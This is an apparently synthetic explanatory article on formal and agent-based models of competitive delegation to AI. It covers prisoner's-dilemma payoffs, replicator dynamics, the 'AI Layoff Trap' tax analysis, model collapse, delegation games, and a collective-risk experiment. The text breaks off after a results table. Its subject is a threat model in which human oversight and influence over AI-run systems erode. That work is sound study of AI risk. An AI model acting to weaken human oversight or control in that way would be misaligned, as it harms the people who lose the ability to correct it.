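# Formal and Agent-Based Models of Competitive Delegation to AI and Human Disempowerment

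## What do models of competitive delegation try to explain?

Competitive delegation happens when people, firms or states give AI systems tasks and decisions that a person would otherwise have handled, because their rivals are doing the same. The person, firm or state on whose behalf the AI acts is called the principal. Some researchers expect this process to end in disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to shape outcomes that matter to them, even if no AI system ever seeks power. To check that expectation, researchers have modelled the process using games between rival firms, equations from evolutionary biology, and simulations of many interacting individuals. These models differ a great deal, but most formalise part of the same verbal argument.

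### The argument in words

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, which is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without that need. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers cannot antagonise them too far. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so the economy is mostly people producing things for other people. States that live on oil revenue are a partial example of what happens when a state needs its people less, since they rely less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them.

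AI that does work better or more cheaply than people removes the need for people to do it, and competition makes it hard to keep using them instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind companies that cede control to AI, and states to face the same pressure from other states. Humans can lose control this way even if nobody intends it.

Governments could tax the AI-run economy and share out the proceeds. This would protect citizens' purchasing power but weaken their influence over the government, because they would rely on the state for income when it no longer depended on their work.

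*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering national security. It argues that those who don't delegate to AI fall behind, each gain in efficiency deepens dependence, people lose the skills to take back command, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) starts with politics instead. Amplified outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient and delegation look rational, and human capacity then declines until people can no longer contest the arrangement. This process doesn't require a rival, so competition may be only one route to disempowerment. Critics dispute these mechanisms, for example in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), but doing so requires stating exactly what the mechanisms are.

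### Six links

A model needs something more definite than a story about drift. The argument breaks into six claims, each of which could be true or false by itself:

1. **Rivals gain by delegating.** A firm that delegates earns more than a similar firm that does not.
2. **Delegation spreads.** The holdouts copy the delegators, or lose customers and close.
3. **Oversight weakens.** The AI systems work too fast, and on too much, for people to check them properly.
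4. **Skill fades.** People who no longer do the work forget how. Kulveit and colleagues add that this can start early: if firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop paying for training in it before the takeover happens.
5. **Influence falls.** People's wishes make less difference to what firms and governments do.
6. **Return becomes hard.** Going back to human work would cost so much that nobody attempts it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to a power grid, which a society cannot shut off without immense cost.

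Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step in such a chain must be justified separately, and that delegation alone does not establish the endpoint. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, a workable replacement for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. For example, a company that hands its payroll to an AI service has fully delegated that task, but it gives up very little control if it can cancel the contract next month.

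The later links are also the vaguest. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

### Four quantities that come apart

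Discussions of this topic often slide between four things:

- *Employment* is how much of the work people do, and are paid for.
- *Skill* is what they could do unaided if the AI stopped.
- *Oversight quality* is how reliably human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.
- *Influence* is how far outcomes depend on what people want, a notion with several competing formal definitions.

Employment, oversight quality, income and influence can change independently. A bank could keep every reviewer on the payroll while the reviewers approve whatever the AI proposes, so employment would hold steady while oversight quality fell to nothing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people stay rich through capital income or government transfers while their share in economic decisions shrinks, so income is also a poor measure of influence.

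People can lose a skill without losing influence, and the reverse, as two examples in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) show. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but little or no power. If a person short of time lets an AI draft their public comment about clearing a local forest, they may submit a view that is not theirs, even though they could have written the comment themselves. *Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment for one person in one situation, but the distinction between skill and influence also applies to collective disempowerment.

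Most models represent only one or two of the four quantities. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, plots a simplified model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks, and wages rise for a while, then collapse before automation is complete. This result is about employment, and extending it to influence requires a further premise, such as that people without wages also lose political weight. That premise may well be right, but the curve is not evidence for it.

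### Two firms and a table

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two firms use AI to settle insurance claims, and each must choose between keeping human review of the AI's decisions and delegating fully. If both keep review, each makes a profit of 3 million a year. A firm that drops review saves 1 million in salaries and takes 1 million of business from its rival because it is faster. But its unchecked mistakes cost each firm 1 million, because customers come to distrust the whole industry. Dropping review therefore adds 1 million to the firm's own profit and takes 2 million from its rival's.

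The table gives the yearly profits in millions, with Firm A's first in each cell.

| | Firm B keeps human review | Firm B delegates fully |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps human review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A delegates fully** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B keeps review, Firm A earns 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. A earns more by delegating whatever B does, so delegating is a **dominant strategy**. The same is true for B, so both delegate and each earns 2. That outcome is a **Nash equilibrium**, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

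Yet both firms would earn 3 if both kept review. A game with this structure is called a **prisoner's dilemma**, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) orders the payoffs as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone (here 4), the reward for joint restraint (3), the punishment for joint defection (2) and the "sucker" payoff for restraint alone (1). The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party does best by making one choice, though all would be better off if all chose otherwise.

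The problem comes from an **externality**, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others and that the chooser therefore ignores. Here, each firm that delegates costs its rival 2 million. Half of that is business the firm captures from its rival. This only moves money from one firm to the other, but it makes delegating profitable, since the salary saving and the firm's own share of the damage to the trade cancel out. The other half is the rival's share of that damage, which leaves both firms poorer in the end.

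If the AI becomes reliable enough that two fully delegating firms earn 3.5 each, and the other payoffs stay the same, delegating is still dominant. Both firms still delegate fully, but they are now better off than with review, so there is no longer a dilemma.

The table shows only the firms' profits. It leaves out the effects on claimants, former reviewers and anyone else whose influence might be at stake, so an agreement that suits both firms could still do those people great harm. A prisoner's dilemma between firms is therefore one route to disempowerment, but disempowerment could also happen without one.

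### From two firms to a population

The two-firm game assumes players who know their payoffs and choose well. An **evolutionary game model** assumes less: strategies that earn more than others spread through a population because others copy them. Suppose each of many firms meets a random rival every year, then looks at some other firm and, if that firm earned more, switches to its strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. This rule of imitation yields what theorists call the replicator dynamics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. Write x for the share of firms that keep review. Up to the choice of time unit,

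dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (average profit with review − average profit without it).

In the original table, firms with review earn 1 + 2x on average and delegators earn 2 + 2x. Delegators always earn 1 million more, so x falls towards zero from any starting point below 100%. If every firm keeps review, the population stays that way because there is no delegator to copy. That state is therefore an equilibrium in the dynamic sense, but an unstable one, because a single delegator is enough to make x start falling.

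Suppose instead that customers can trace mistakes to a firm that delegates alone and punish it, so that it earns 2.5 rather than the 4 in the original table. Each firm now does best by matching its rival, keeping review if the rival keeps it and delegating if the rival delegates. When a share x of firms keep review, average profits are 1 + 2x with review and 2 + 0.5x without it, and the two are equal when x is two thirds. Review therefore spreads to all firms if 70% start with it, but disappears if only 60% do.

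That two-thirds mark is a **tipping boundary**, the line between starting points that lead to one long-run outcome and those that lead to another. The exact figure depends on the invented payoffs. Whether a boundary exists matters for policy, because if there is one, a temporary subsidy for human review could move the industry across it permanently. In the original table, which has no such boundary, the subsidy's effect would fade soon after it ended.

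Equations like these make the simplifying assumption that every firm is equally likely to meet every other. An **agent-based model** drops this assumption and simulates many individuals who follow stated rules, each with its own neighbours, history and characteristics. The modeller runs it to see what pattern their interaction produces.

The difference can change the result. Nowak and May, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, placed players on a square grid and let each play the prisoner's dilemma only with its neighbours. With a temptation payoff of 2.8 and a reward of 1.1, defectors took over within six rounds in the run shown there, as the replicator equation predicts. With the temptation cut to 1.2, cooperators and defectors settled into a lasting cycle of coexistence, although defection was still the dominant strategy and the replicator equation still predicts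 that it takes over.

### What a model can establish

If the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S and firms copy whoever earns more, it is mathematically certain that human review will disappear from a well-mixed population with at least one delegator. A model is useful for showing that a conclusion follows from stated premises, and sometimes for exposing a premise that the prose version needed but left out. Work on the equations can't establish whether any real insurance market has payoffs in that order.

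Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show that certain conditions could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which show that they did. Šešelja, in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, ties this distinction to the model's target, arguing that a model can explain how a phenomenon came about if it represents a real phenomenon, but not if it represents only a logical possibility.

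The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) distinguishes verification, which is checking that the program does what its designer intended, from validation, which is checking that the model resembles its target. Validation covers whether the model's mechanisms and inputs are plausible, and whether its output matches existing observations or predicts new ones. Calibration, which means choosing the model's parameters so that its output matches observed data, falls short of the predictive test because a flexible model can fit almost any past data. A result that holds when the modeller varies the parameters, assumptions or mathematical framework is less likely to be an artefact of one simplification, though every version of the model may share the same mistake.

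To validate the model for the insurance firms, researchers would start with the lower-left and upper-right cells of the table. They would have to find firms that kept human review while their competitors dropped it, and see what those firms earned.

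## Why would competing firms hand more work to AI than suits them all?

The insurance example used invented payoffs, whereas *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives them from wages, costs and customers' incomes. In its model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces people with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but the people it lays off used to spend their pay at many firms, so other firms lose most of that spending. If every firm reasons this way, they all lay off more people than is good for their own shareholders.

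### The model, step by step

A sector has N identical firms with L tasks each. At first, a worker does each task for a wage w. Then AI becomes able to do any task equally well for a lower cost c. Each firm chooses a share α of its tasks to automate, which means giving them to AI and laying off the workers. Each automated task saves the firm s = w − c. The firm automates the easiest tasks first and finds each further one harder to integrate, so automation also costs the firm ½kLα² in total, where k measures this friction.

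Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's goods. Someone who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the old wage from a new job, benefits or other sources. Each automated task therefore takes away spending of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

In the basic version owners buy nothing from the sector, so their extra profit doesn't make up for this. All firms produce the same amount and sell it at the same price. They therefore share the sector's revenue equally, and a firm that automates a task bears only ℓ/N of the spending it removes. Let ᾱ be the average share automated across the sector, and Π₀ a firm's profit if nobody automates. Firm i's profit is then

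π_i = Π₀ + L(sα_i − ℓᾱ − ½kα_i²).

If the firm automates slightly more, it gains s per task, pays kα_i in friction and loses ℓ/N in revenue. Profit is highest where these balance, at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

Rivals' choices are missing from this formula. They affect how much the firm earns, but not which rate earns it the most. The rate is therefore a dominant strategy, and a firm that foresees the whole process still chooses it. Firms that set one common rate to maximise their joint profit would have to count all of ℓ, and would choose (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two rates is

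ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k,

which grows with the number of firms. If a formula gives a rate below 0 or above 100%, the firm stops at that limit and the gap changes accordingly.

### Five firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3 as an illustration, not an estimate. These values give s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. With k = 1 and five firms, each firm automates 63% of its tasks, although automating 35% would maximise their joint profit.

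The table shows how the outcome depends on the number of firms. The last two columns compare it with no automation, as a percentage of the original wage bill.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in owners' profit | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1% | −24.5% |
| 2 | 53% | +4.6% | −36.8% |
| 5 | 63% | +2.2% | −44.1% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | −49.0% |

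With very many firms, the owners lay off 70% of their workers and end up exactly as rich as they were before AI arrived. They break even exactly only because the numbers chosen here make s twice ℓ. If AI cost 0.4 instead of 0.3, the owners would end up poorer by 3% of the wage bill, although they could have gained about 3% if every firm had laid off only 25% of its workers.

Suppose the five firms have agreed on 35%, and one of them goes to 63%. Its gain rises from 6.1% to 10.0% of its wage bill, and each of the other four loses 2.0%. If instead four firms go to 63% and one stays at 35%, the one that stays ends up 1.7% worse off than before AI existed.

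### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The choice between 35% and 63% is a prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs of 10.0, 6.1, 2.2 and −1.7 follow the order T > R > P > S. The same order holds whenever both rates lie strictly between 0 and 100%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also present a version without friction, where k = 0 and each firm automates everything or nothing. Full automation is dominant if s is greater than ℓ/N, but it hurts the owners only if s is also less than ℓ. Without friction, all five firms in the example would automate everything, and each would gain 35% of its wage bill because s (0.7) is greater than ℓ (0.35). The owners would face a dilemma only if AI cost between 65% and 93% of a worker's wage.

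This dilemma therefore goes away as AI gets cheaper. As c approaches zero, s approaches the full wage, and ℓ can't exceed the full wage because λ and 1 − η are both at most 1. Owners who can get nearly free AI and have no trouble integrating it benefit from replacing all their workers, though the workers in the example would lose 70% of their income.

Something similar happens with a little friction. If k is 0.5 and AI costs 0.1, the dominant rate and the jointly best rate are both 100%, so the gap is zero. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating a zero gap as good news, and suggest comparing the outcome with what a planner who also values workers' income would choose. In this case, a planner who put more than about 7% of the weight on workers' income, and the rest on owners' profits, would want less than full automation. In the five-firm example with k = 1, a weight of one third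 on workers' income is enough for the planner to forbid automation altogether.

The gap also closes for a monopolist, because it bears all of ℓ, and when η = 1, because workers who recover their whole income keep spending as before. If new jobs paid more than the old ones, η would exceed 1 and competing firms would automate too little, since each would capture only a fraction of the extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1 because earlier waves of layoffs left workers with large, lasting earnings losses.

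### What changes when the assumptions do

The paper tests the result by relaxing its basic assumptions one at a time. More productive AI widens the gap between the rate of automation firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly. If an automated task yields more output than a human one, a firm that automates faster than its rivals takes some of their sales. When all firms do this, none gains share, but each automates more than before, while the jointly best rate stays the same. Cheaper AI raises both rates equally as long as neither has reached its limit, so the gap stays the same.

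Falling wages narrow the gap between how much work firms hand to AI and how much would suit them all, because they shrink both what a firm saves by replacing a worker and the spending lost when that worker's pay stops. But with N firms, each still bears only 1/N of the spending it removes, and the gap closes fully only as wages approach the cost of AI, when the workers who kept their jobs are poor too.

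Free entry doesn't solve the problem either. In the frictionless version of the model, when entry is cheap, firms keep entering and all of them automate everything. At intermediate entry costs, entry by one more firm would trigger full automation, which would make entering unprofitable, so that firm stays out. The existing firms then keep their workers and earn comfortable profits. The formal results on entry all assume that ℓ exceeds s, so they don't cover the example with cheap AI.

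Owners' spending matters more. If owners spend half of their profits in the sector, the five firms behave as if there were only three and automate 58% instead of 63%. Without friction, the same spending would remove the externality entirely. In general, removing it requires owners to spend at least ℓ/s of their profits in the sector, a share that falls as AI gets cheaper. When ℓ exceeds s, the required share is more than 100%, so owners' spending can't remove the externality entirely in the cases where automation harms owners most.

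### Why a tax?

A policy changes how much firms automate only if it changes the condition s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. A universal basic income, paid equally to everyone from general revenue, adds a constant to demand and does not directly change the condition. It can widen the gap between the automation firms choose and the level that would suit them all, because higher demand attracts more firms. A tax on profits does not change the condition either, because the same level of automation maximises a firm's profit whether it keeps 80% of that profit or all of it. Retraining and employee shareholding reduce ℓ, but they close the gap only if they replace all of the lost spending.

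Agreements between firms to limit automation are hard to sustain because a single firm can gain more by leaving. If all five agree to automate 35% of their work, each gains 6.1% of its wage bill. If one then leaves, the other four would do best to move to 42%, and the firm that left would gain 8.1%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated, and that punishment comes too late once the workers have gone.

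A tax on each automated task enters the condition directly. Set at ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.28 in the example, the tax equals the loss a firm imposes on its rivals by automating the task, and the five firms choose 35%. Whether their owners would welcome the tax depends on how the revenue is used. If the government returns it to the firms in equal lump sums, each firm gains the full 6.1%. If the government keeps it, each firm ends up 3.7% worse off than before AI, which is also worse than competing without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend the revenue on displaced workers, which raises η and lowers the tax needed later.

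The tax performs best among the six policies compared, but a limit on layoffs isn't one of them. A regulator who could measure automation well enough to tax it could presumably also cap it at 35%, so the case for a tax over other binding rules has to rest on practical grounds that the model leaves out. The writer of *marx keynes and ai*, an essay about the model in the newsletter Unpopular Front, recognises Marx's idea that competition forces firms to undermine the system they all live on. The writer thinks a tax looks too mild for the problem and calls for social coordination of investment instead. That would work as well in the model, since anyone able to set all N rates at once could choose the best one.

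### Where does the money go?

Much of the income that workers lose goes to owners as profit, and owners spend elsewhere, save or lend whatever they don't spend in this sector. In a frictionless economy, other industries would grow, or interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed and spent the savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich people's extra spending goes to luxuries that mass-market firms can't quickly start making, and that interest rates can't fall much once they are near zero. These arguments about real economies are reasonable grounds for assuming that the money leaves the sector, but the model itself doesn't derive that outcome.

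A related reason for doubt is that the model adds up wages and profits in money, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. In the basic version, every task yields one unit of output whoever performs it, so total output never falls. When spending drops, the price drops until everything sells, so owners lose revenue but buyers get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge the omission of buyers' gains when they discuss more productive AI.

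The missing demand is very small in one calibration. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), the gains of shareholders and other workers offset 85.8% of the loss to workers whose jobs AI exposes, leaving a shortfall of about a third of a cent per dollar of AI profit. If such profits reached 5% of GDP, the shortfall would be roughly 0.02% of GDP. This is an estimate of scale, not a measurement, and it depends on the model's assumptions about who owns shares and how they spend. Still, anyone who thinks the demand effect is large needs to explain why owners' spending would offset so much less of the loss than it does in this model.

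*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) also links payrolls to demand, but its firms choose between using AI to replace workers and using it to make them more productive. Other firms' payrolls affect which choice is more profitable, so replacing workers is the better choice only if a firm expects enough others to do it, rather than a dominant strategy. A sector could settle in either state, with a tipping boundary between them, and if firms all expected one another to keep their workers, none would have a reason to replace its own. A temporary subsidy might then be enough, whereas the tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* has to stay in place for as long as the loss of spending lasts.

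*The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the erosion of workers' capabilities to the original equations. With identical firms, both automation rates and the corrective tax stay the same. When some firms automate more than others, the total loss is larger, so assuming identical firms may understate the damage.

### When the shared resource is checking

Competitors can use up shared standards of checking as well as customers' income. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this as a prisoner's dilemma between responsible and delegative use of AI. Responsible users rebuild the AI's reasoning for themselves or audit its output before relying on it, while delegative users accept whatever looks good enough. Everyone benefits from reliable documents, but one person's checking adds very little to their overall reliability, so each person is tempted to skip it and rely on everyone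 else's.

*The AI Layoff Trap* derives the order of its payoffs from wages, costs and spending, whereas Hila assumes the prisoner's dilemma order, T > R > P > S. Hila's table leaves out the cost of checking and the losses from undetected errors, so readers can't use it to tell whether, for example, accountants face this dilemma and radiologists don't.

Hila then describes three collective outcomes that individual habits might produce. If people don't communicate, careless delegation may take over. If they watch and talk to their colleagues, a minority of careful users may persist. If institutions impose audits and rules about disclosing sources, careful use may become the norm. All three are plausible, but Hila doesn't derive the conditions under which each would occur.

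The part about lock-in does have an equation. The benefit of following the common path A when n people follow it is

U = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the advantage of doing what others do. Hila assumes that quality falls as adoption rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. To see how this could trap people, measure n as a share of the population and suppose that C = 1, r = 0.5, and quality falls from 1 to 0.6 as everyone joins. The benefit to each user still rises from 1 to 1.1, so everyone keeps joining while the work gets worse. If r were 0.3, the benefit would fall to 0.9, and joining would become less attractive as the crowd grew. A full account of lock-in would also need the benefit of the alternative path, which the equation leaves out.

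The two halves of the argument are also in some tension. In a prisoner's dilemma, careless delegation benefits even the first person to try it. In the lock-in story, careful users stop being careful because most people already have, which suggests a tipping point. Keeping enough careful members could therefore be enough to protect a profession's standards under lock-in, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

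### When the shared resource is human work

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, prove much more. The resource here is the stock of human-made text, images and code from which AI systems learn. Models retrained on the output of earlier models can lose variety and accuracy, a problem called **model collapse**.

In their game, people meet in pairs to produce something together, and each can work, do nothing or use AI. Working lowers a person's own payoff by c_h and adds b/2 to the payoff of each member of the pair. Using AI lowers it by a smaller amount, c_a, and adds a/2 to each. People copy whoever earns more, following the replicator dynamics. Collapse reduces the value of AI work as more people use AI, according to the equation a = b − mx, where x is the share of people using AI and m is the severity of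 the collapse.

Without AI, people do the work only if their own share of the benefit, b/2, exceeds its cost. For tasks that fail this test, perhaps including routine transcription, AI can't make things worse, because nobody would have done them otherwise. The theorem covers tasks that people would have done without AI, such as journalism or fiction, when collapse is severe enough that human work and AI use settle into a stable mix.

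If the two coexist, they must pay equally well, or people would still be switching. Someone who uses AI saves c_h − c_a in effort and loses (b − a)/2 through the lower quality of the product, so these two amounts must be equal. But the partner also loses (b − a)/2. The AI user breaks even and the partner is worse off by c_h − c_a. Compared with a world without AI, average welfare therefore changes by

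−x(c_h − c_a),

which is always negative.

With b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2, half the population ends up using AI, and average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Welfare would be highest, at about 2.53, if only one person in eight used it. Whenever the two kinds of work coexist in this model, people use four times as much AI as would be best. If collapse is mild (m = 0.4), everybody uses AI and welfare rises to 2.6.

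The proof works for any smooth relationship between AI use and quality, as long as quality is falling with use at the point where the two kinds of work coexist. It also requires that partners share the product. If people bore the whole loss of quality from their own use of AI, human work and AI work would yield the same return as human work did before, and society would end up where it started. Collapse alone would cancel all of the gains, and sharing leaves society worse off than it was before AI.

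Baumann and colleagues assume the collapse rather than derive it. In their game, the AI's quality depends on how many people currently use it, but real developers can filter their training data, pay for human work or keep an older model. They also assume that human work is at least as good as AI work. Where AI does the task better, the kind of mixture the theorem describes can't arise.

They also argue that a stable mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm. This holds in their game, which has a single task that everyone is equally good at. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the jointly best outcome is a mixture, with 35% of tasks automated, because some are harder to automate than others. A newsroom that uses AI for transcripts and reporters for interviews isn't evidence for either model.

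Habit can make the losses much larger. Baumann and colleagues model a routine task, where AI always helps, and a creative task, where it harms, and assume that people treat both the same way. In their illustration, AI lowers welfare from 2.0 to 1.88 if people do only creative work. If routine work takes up 56% of their time, AI lowers welfare from 1.55 to 0.80, because AI is so useful for the routine task that everyone uses it for both. Beyond about 62%, welfare is higher with AI, since people without it would stop working altogether. A weaker form of the effect appears even when switching between approaches is very easy.

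### From too much automation to too little influence

None of these models contains a variable for influence. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, α is a share of tasks, so it tracks employment, and the welfare measures add up wages and profits. A benefit payment counts as much as a wage toward the fraction η. If a government taxed the AI-run economy and paid every displaced worker their full old wage, η would equal 1, the gap would close, and the five firms would automate 70% of their tasks, a level that needs no correction in the model. Yet Kulveit and colleagues expect almost exactly this arrangement to weaken people's influence.

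The jointly best rate of automation is no safer as a policy target, because it is the rate that is best for the firms' owners. When AI is cheap and there is little friction, that rate reaches 100%, so a tax that brought firms exactly to it would leave nobody employed in the sector.

A modeller who wants to draw conclusions about human influence from automation has to add a premise about how people exert that influence. If they exert it mainly as customers, their spending is a rough measure of it. With five firms, the workers' spending in the sector falls by 44%, compared with 25% at the automation rate that is best for the firms jointly. If people exert influence by striking, it depends on whether the remaining staff could still stop production. They might keep that power after half the jobs are lost, then lose it when a few more go. If people exert influence mainly by voting, automation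 in one sector may have no direct effect on it, and the argument would have to show how governments come to need their voters less.

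## What happens when several people's AI agents deal with one another?

In the models covered so far, AI does a task but never deals with anyone else's AI. If a shop's agent orders stock from a supplier that also uses an agent, the result depends on how the two agents behave together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study this situation in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a **delegation game**, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Their actions produce two sets of payoffs, one based on the agents' objectives and the other on what the outcomes are worth to the principals.

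### Control and cooperation

Delegation can go wrong because an agent fails its principal (a control problem) or because the agents do badly together (a cooperation problem). Either problem can come from the agents' objectives (alignment) or their competence (capability).

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Does the agent's objective match its principal's? | Does the agent choose well, given its objective? |
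| **Cooperation** | Do the agents' objectives agree with each other? | Do the agents reach good joint outcomes even where their objectives differ? |

Sourbut and colleagues use the example of two self-driving cars that can each take the autobahn or a road along the beach. The autobahn is worth 6 and the beach road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 by the beach. Suppose that each car's objective is exactly its passenger's. The payoffs, with Car 1's first, are then:

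| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns, with only one on the autobahn each day, each passenger would average 4. Both passengers get a quarter less than they could have, even though both cars are perfectly obedient and neither has miscalculated.

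This is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because on any single day the passenger sent to the beach gets 2 and would rather sit in traffic. The cars can do better only if they can agree to take turns or one passenger can compensate the other, and making a car more obedient to its own passenger doesn't provide a way to do either.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues give each cell of the first table a number between 0 and 1.

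**Individual alignment** compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. Because the units are arbitrary, each set of payoffs is first shifted and rescaled to a standard size, and the measure is then

IA = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two rescaled sets).

With the scaling used in the paper's experiments, IA equals 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the agent's payoffs and the principal's. IA is 1 if they have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. If the first passenger liked the beach road as much as the car favours the autobahn, with the payoffs of the two roads swapped, ρ would be −1/3 and IA about 0.18. IA would stay above zero because passenger and car would still agree that an empty road is better than a crowded one.

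**Individual capability** (IC) measures where an agent's payoff falls between those of its worst and best possible replies to what the others do. When the other car is on the autobahn, the worst reply earns 2 and the best earns 3. A car that chooses by coin toss averages 2.5, halfway between the two, so its capability is 0.5.

**Collective alignment** (CA) measures how close each agent's payoffs are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff. Agents with more at stake get more weight. For the two cars, CA is about 0.35.

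**Collective capability** (CC) measures how much of the loss from self-interest the agents avoid. When every agent replies perfectly, CC is 0 if they do no better than the worst equilibrium and 1 if they reach the highest possible average payoff. The cars score 0 if both take the autobahn and 1 if they take turns.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents can fail to cooperate even when their objectives nearly agree. In some games with perfect control and almost perfect collective alignment, the only equilibrium is close to the worst possible outcome. One example is the traveller's dilemma, in which two agents each submit a claim between 2 and 100. Both principals receive the lower claim, but the principal whose agent claimed less also takes 2 from the other. Collective alignment is above 0.9, since both principals mostly want the lower claim to be high. But if one agent claims 100, the other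 does best to claim 99, to which the best reply is 98, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

### From the measures to principals' welfare

The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. Their average payoff falls short of the best achievable by at most

(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The sum over the n principals is the cost of agents pursuing the wrong objectives, where m̂ᵢ is how much principal i has at stake and K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. In the square brackets, w₀ is the agents' average payoff in the worst equilibrium, w_ε is the lowest it can be given the agents' mistakes, and w* is the highest it can be. The brackets contain the cost of mistakes and the cost of failing to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. For the obedient cars, every term is zero except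 the cost of failing to cooperate, which is (1 − 0)(4 − 3) = 1, exactly what each passenger loses.

The remainder R covers whether the agents give each principal's stakes the right weight, which they must do to reach the highest total. Suppose one passenger is rushing to hospital, so every difference between outcomes matters ten times as much to her as to the other passenger. Her car ranks the outcomes exactly as she does, so its individual alignment is 1. But if both cars' objectives are on the same scale, nothing in those objectives favours giving her the autobahn. Perfect scores on control and collective capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

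Collective alignment sets a different limit. The less the agents' objectives agree, the further the best achievable outcome can fall short of one in which everyone gets their favourite result at once. For the cars, the best achievable average is 4, compared with 6 if both got their favourite result. More skill can't close that gap, because the two cars can't each have the autobahn to themselves.

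To test the theorem, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and averaged the principals' welfare over 25 games at each step. Welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability in these small games. The relationship also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser.

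These tests check the mathematics, but they provide little evidence about real AI agents. The program selected the outcomes consistent with the capability scores it had been given, so no agent chose anything.

The scores are harder to measure in practice. In a further test on 100 random games, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer who sees only what agents did can't tell how much better they could have done. The method therefore needs records of the same agents acting both alone and together, and a regulator watching a live market would rarely have both.

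### Do people cooperate better through agents?

Principals never act themselves in a delegation game, so the game can't show whether they would have done better without agents. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested this with people in a laboratory. Six participants each started with 40 units of money. Over ten rounds, each could pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round into a common pot. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost everything. Paying 2 units every round was a fair share and left a participant with 20, but someone who paid nothing could keep all 40 if the others made up the difference.

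In some groups, participants played for themselves. In others, each participant chose one of five simple agents before the game and then could only watch. Three of the agents paid a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4), one paid only when the others had recently paid little, and one paid only when they had recently paid a lot. In a third set, participants programmed an agent by setting its first payment and its responses to what the others paid. Each group in a fourth set combined three people with three agents taken from successful groups in the third set.

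| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

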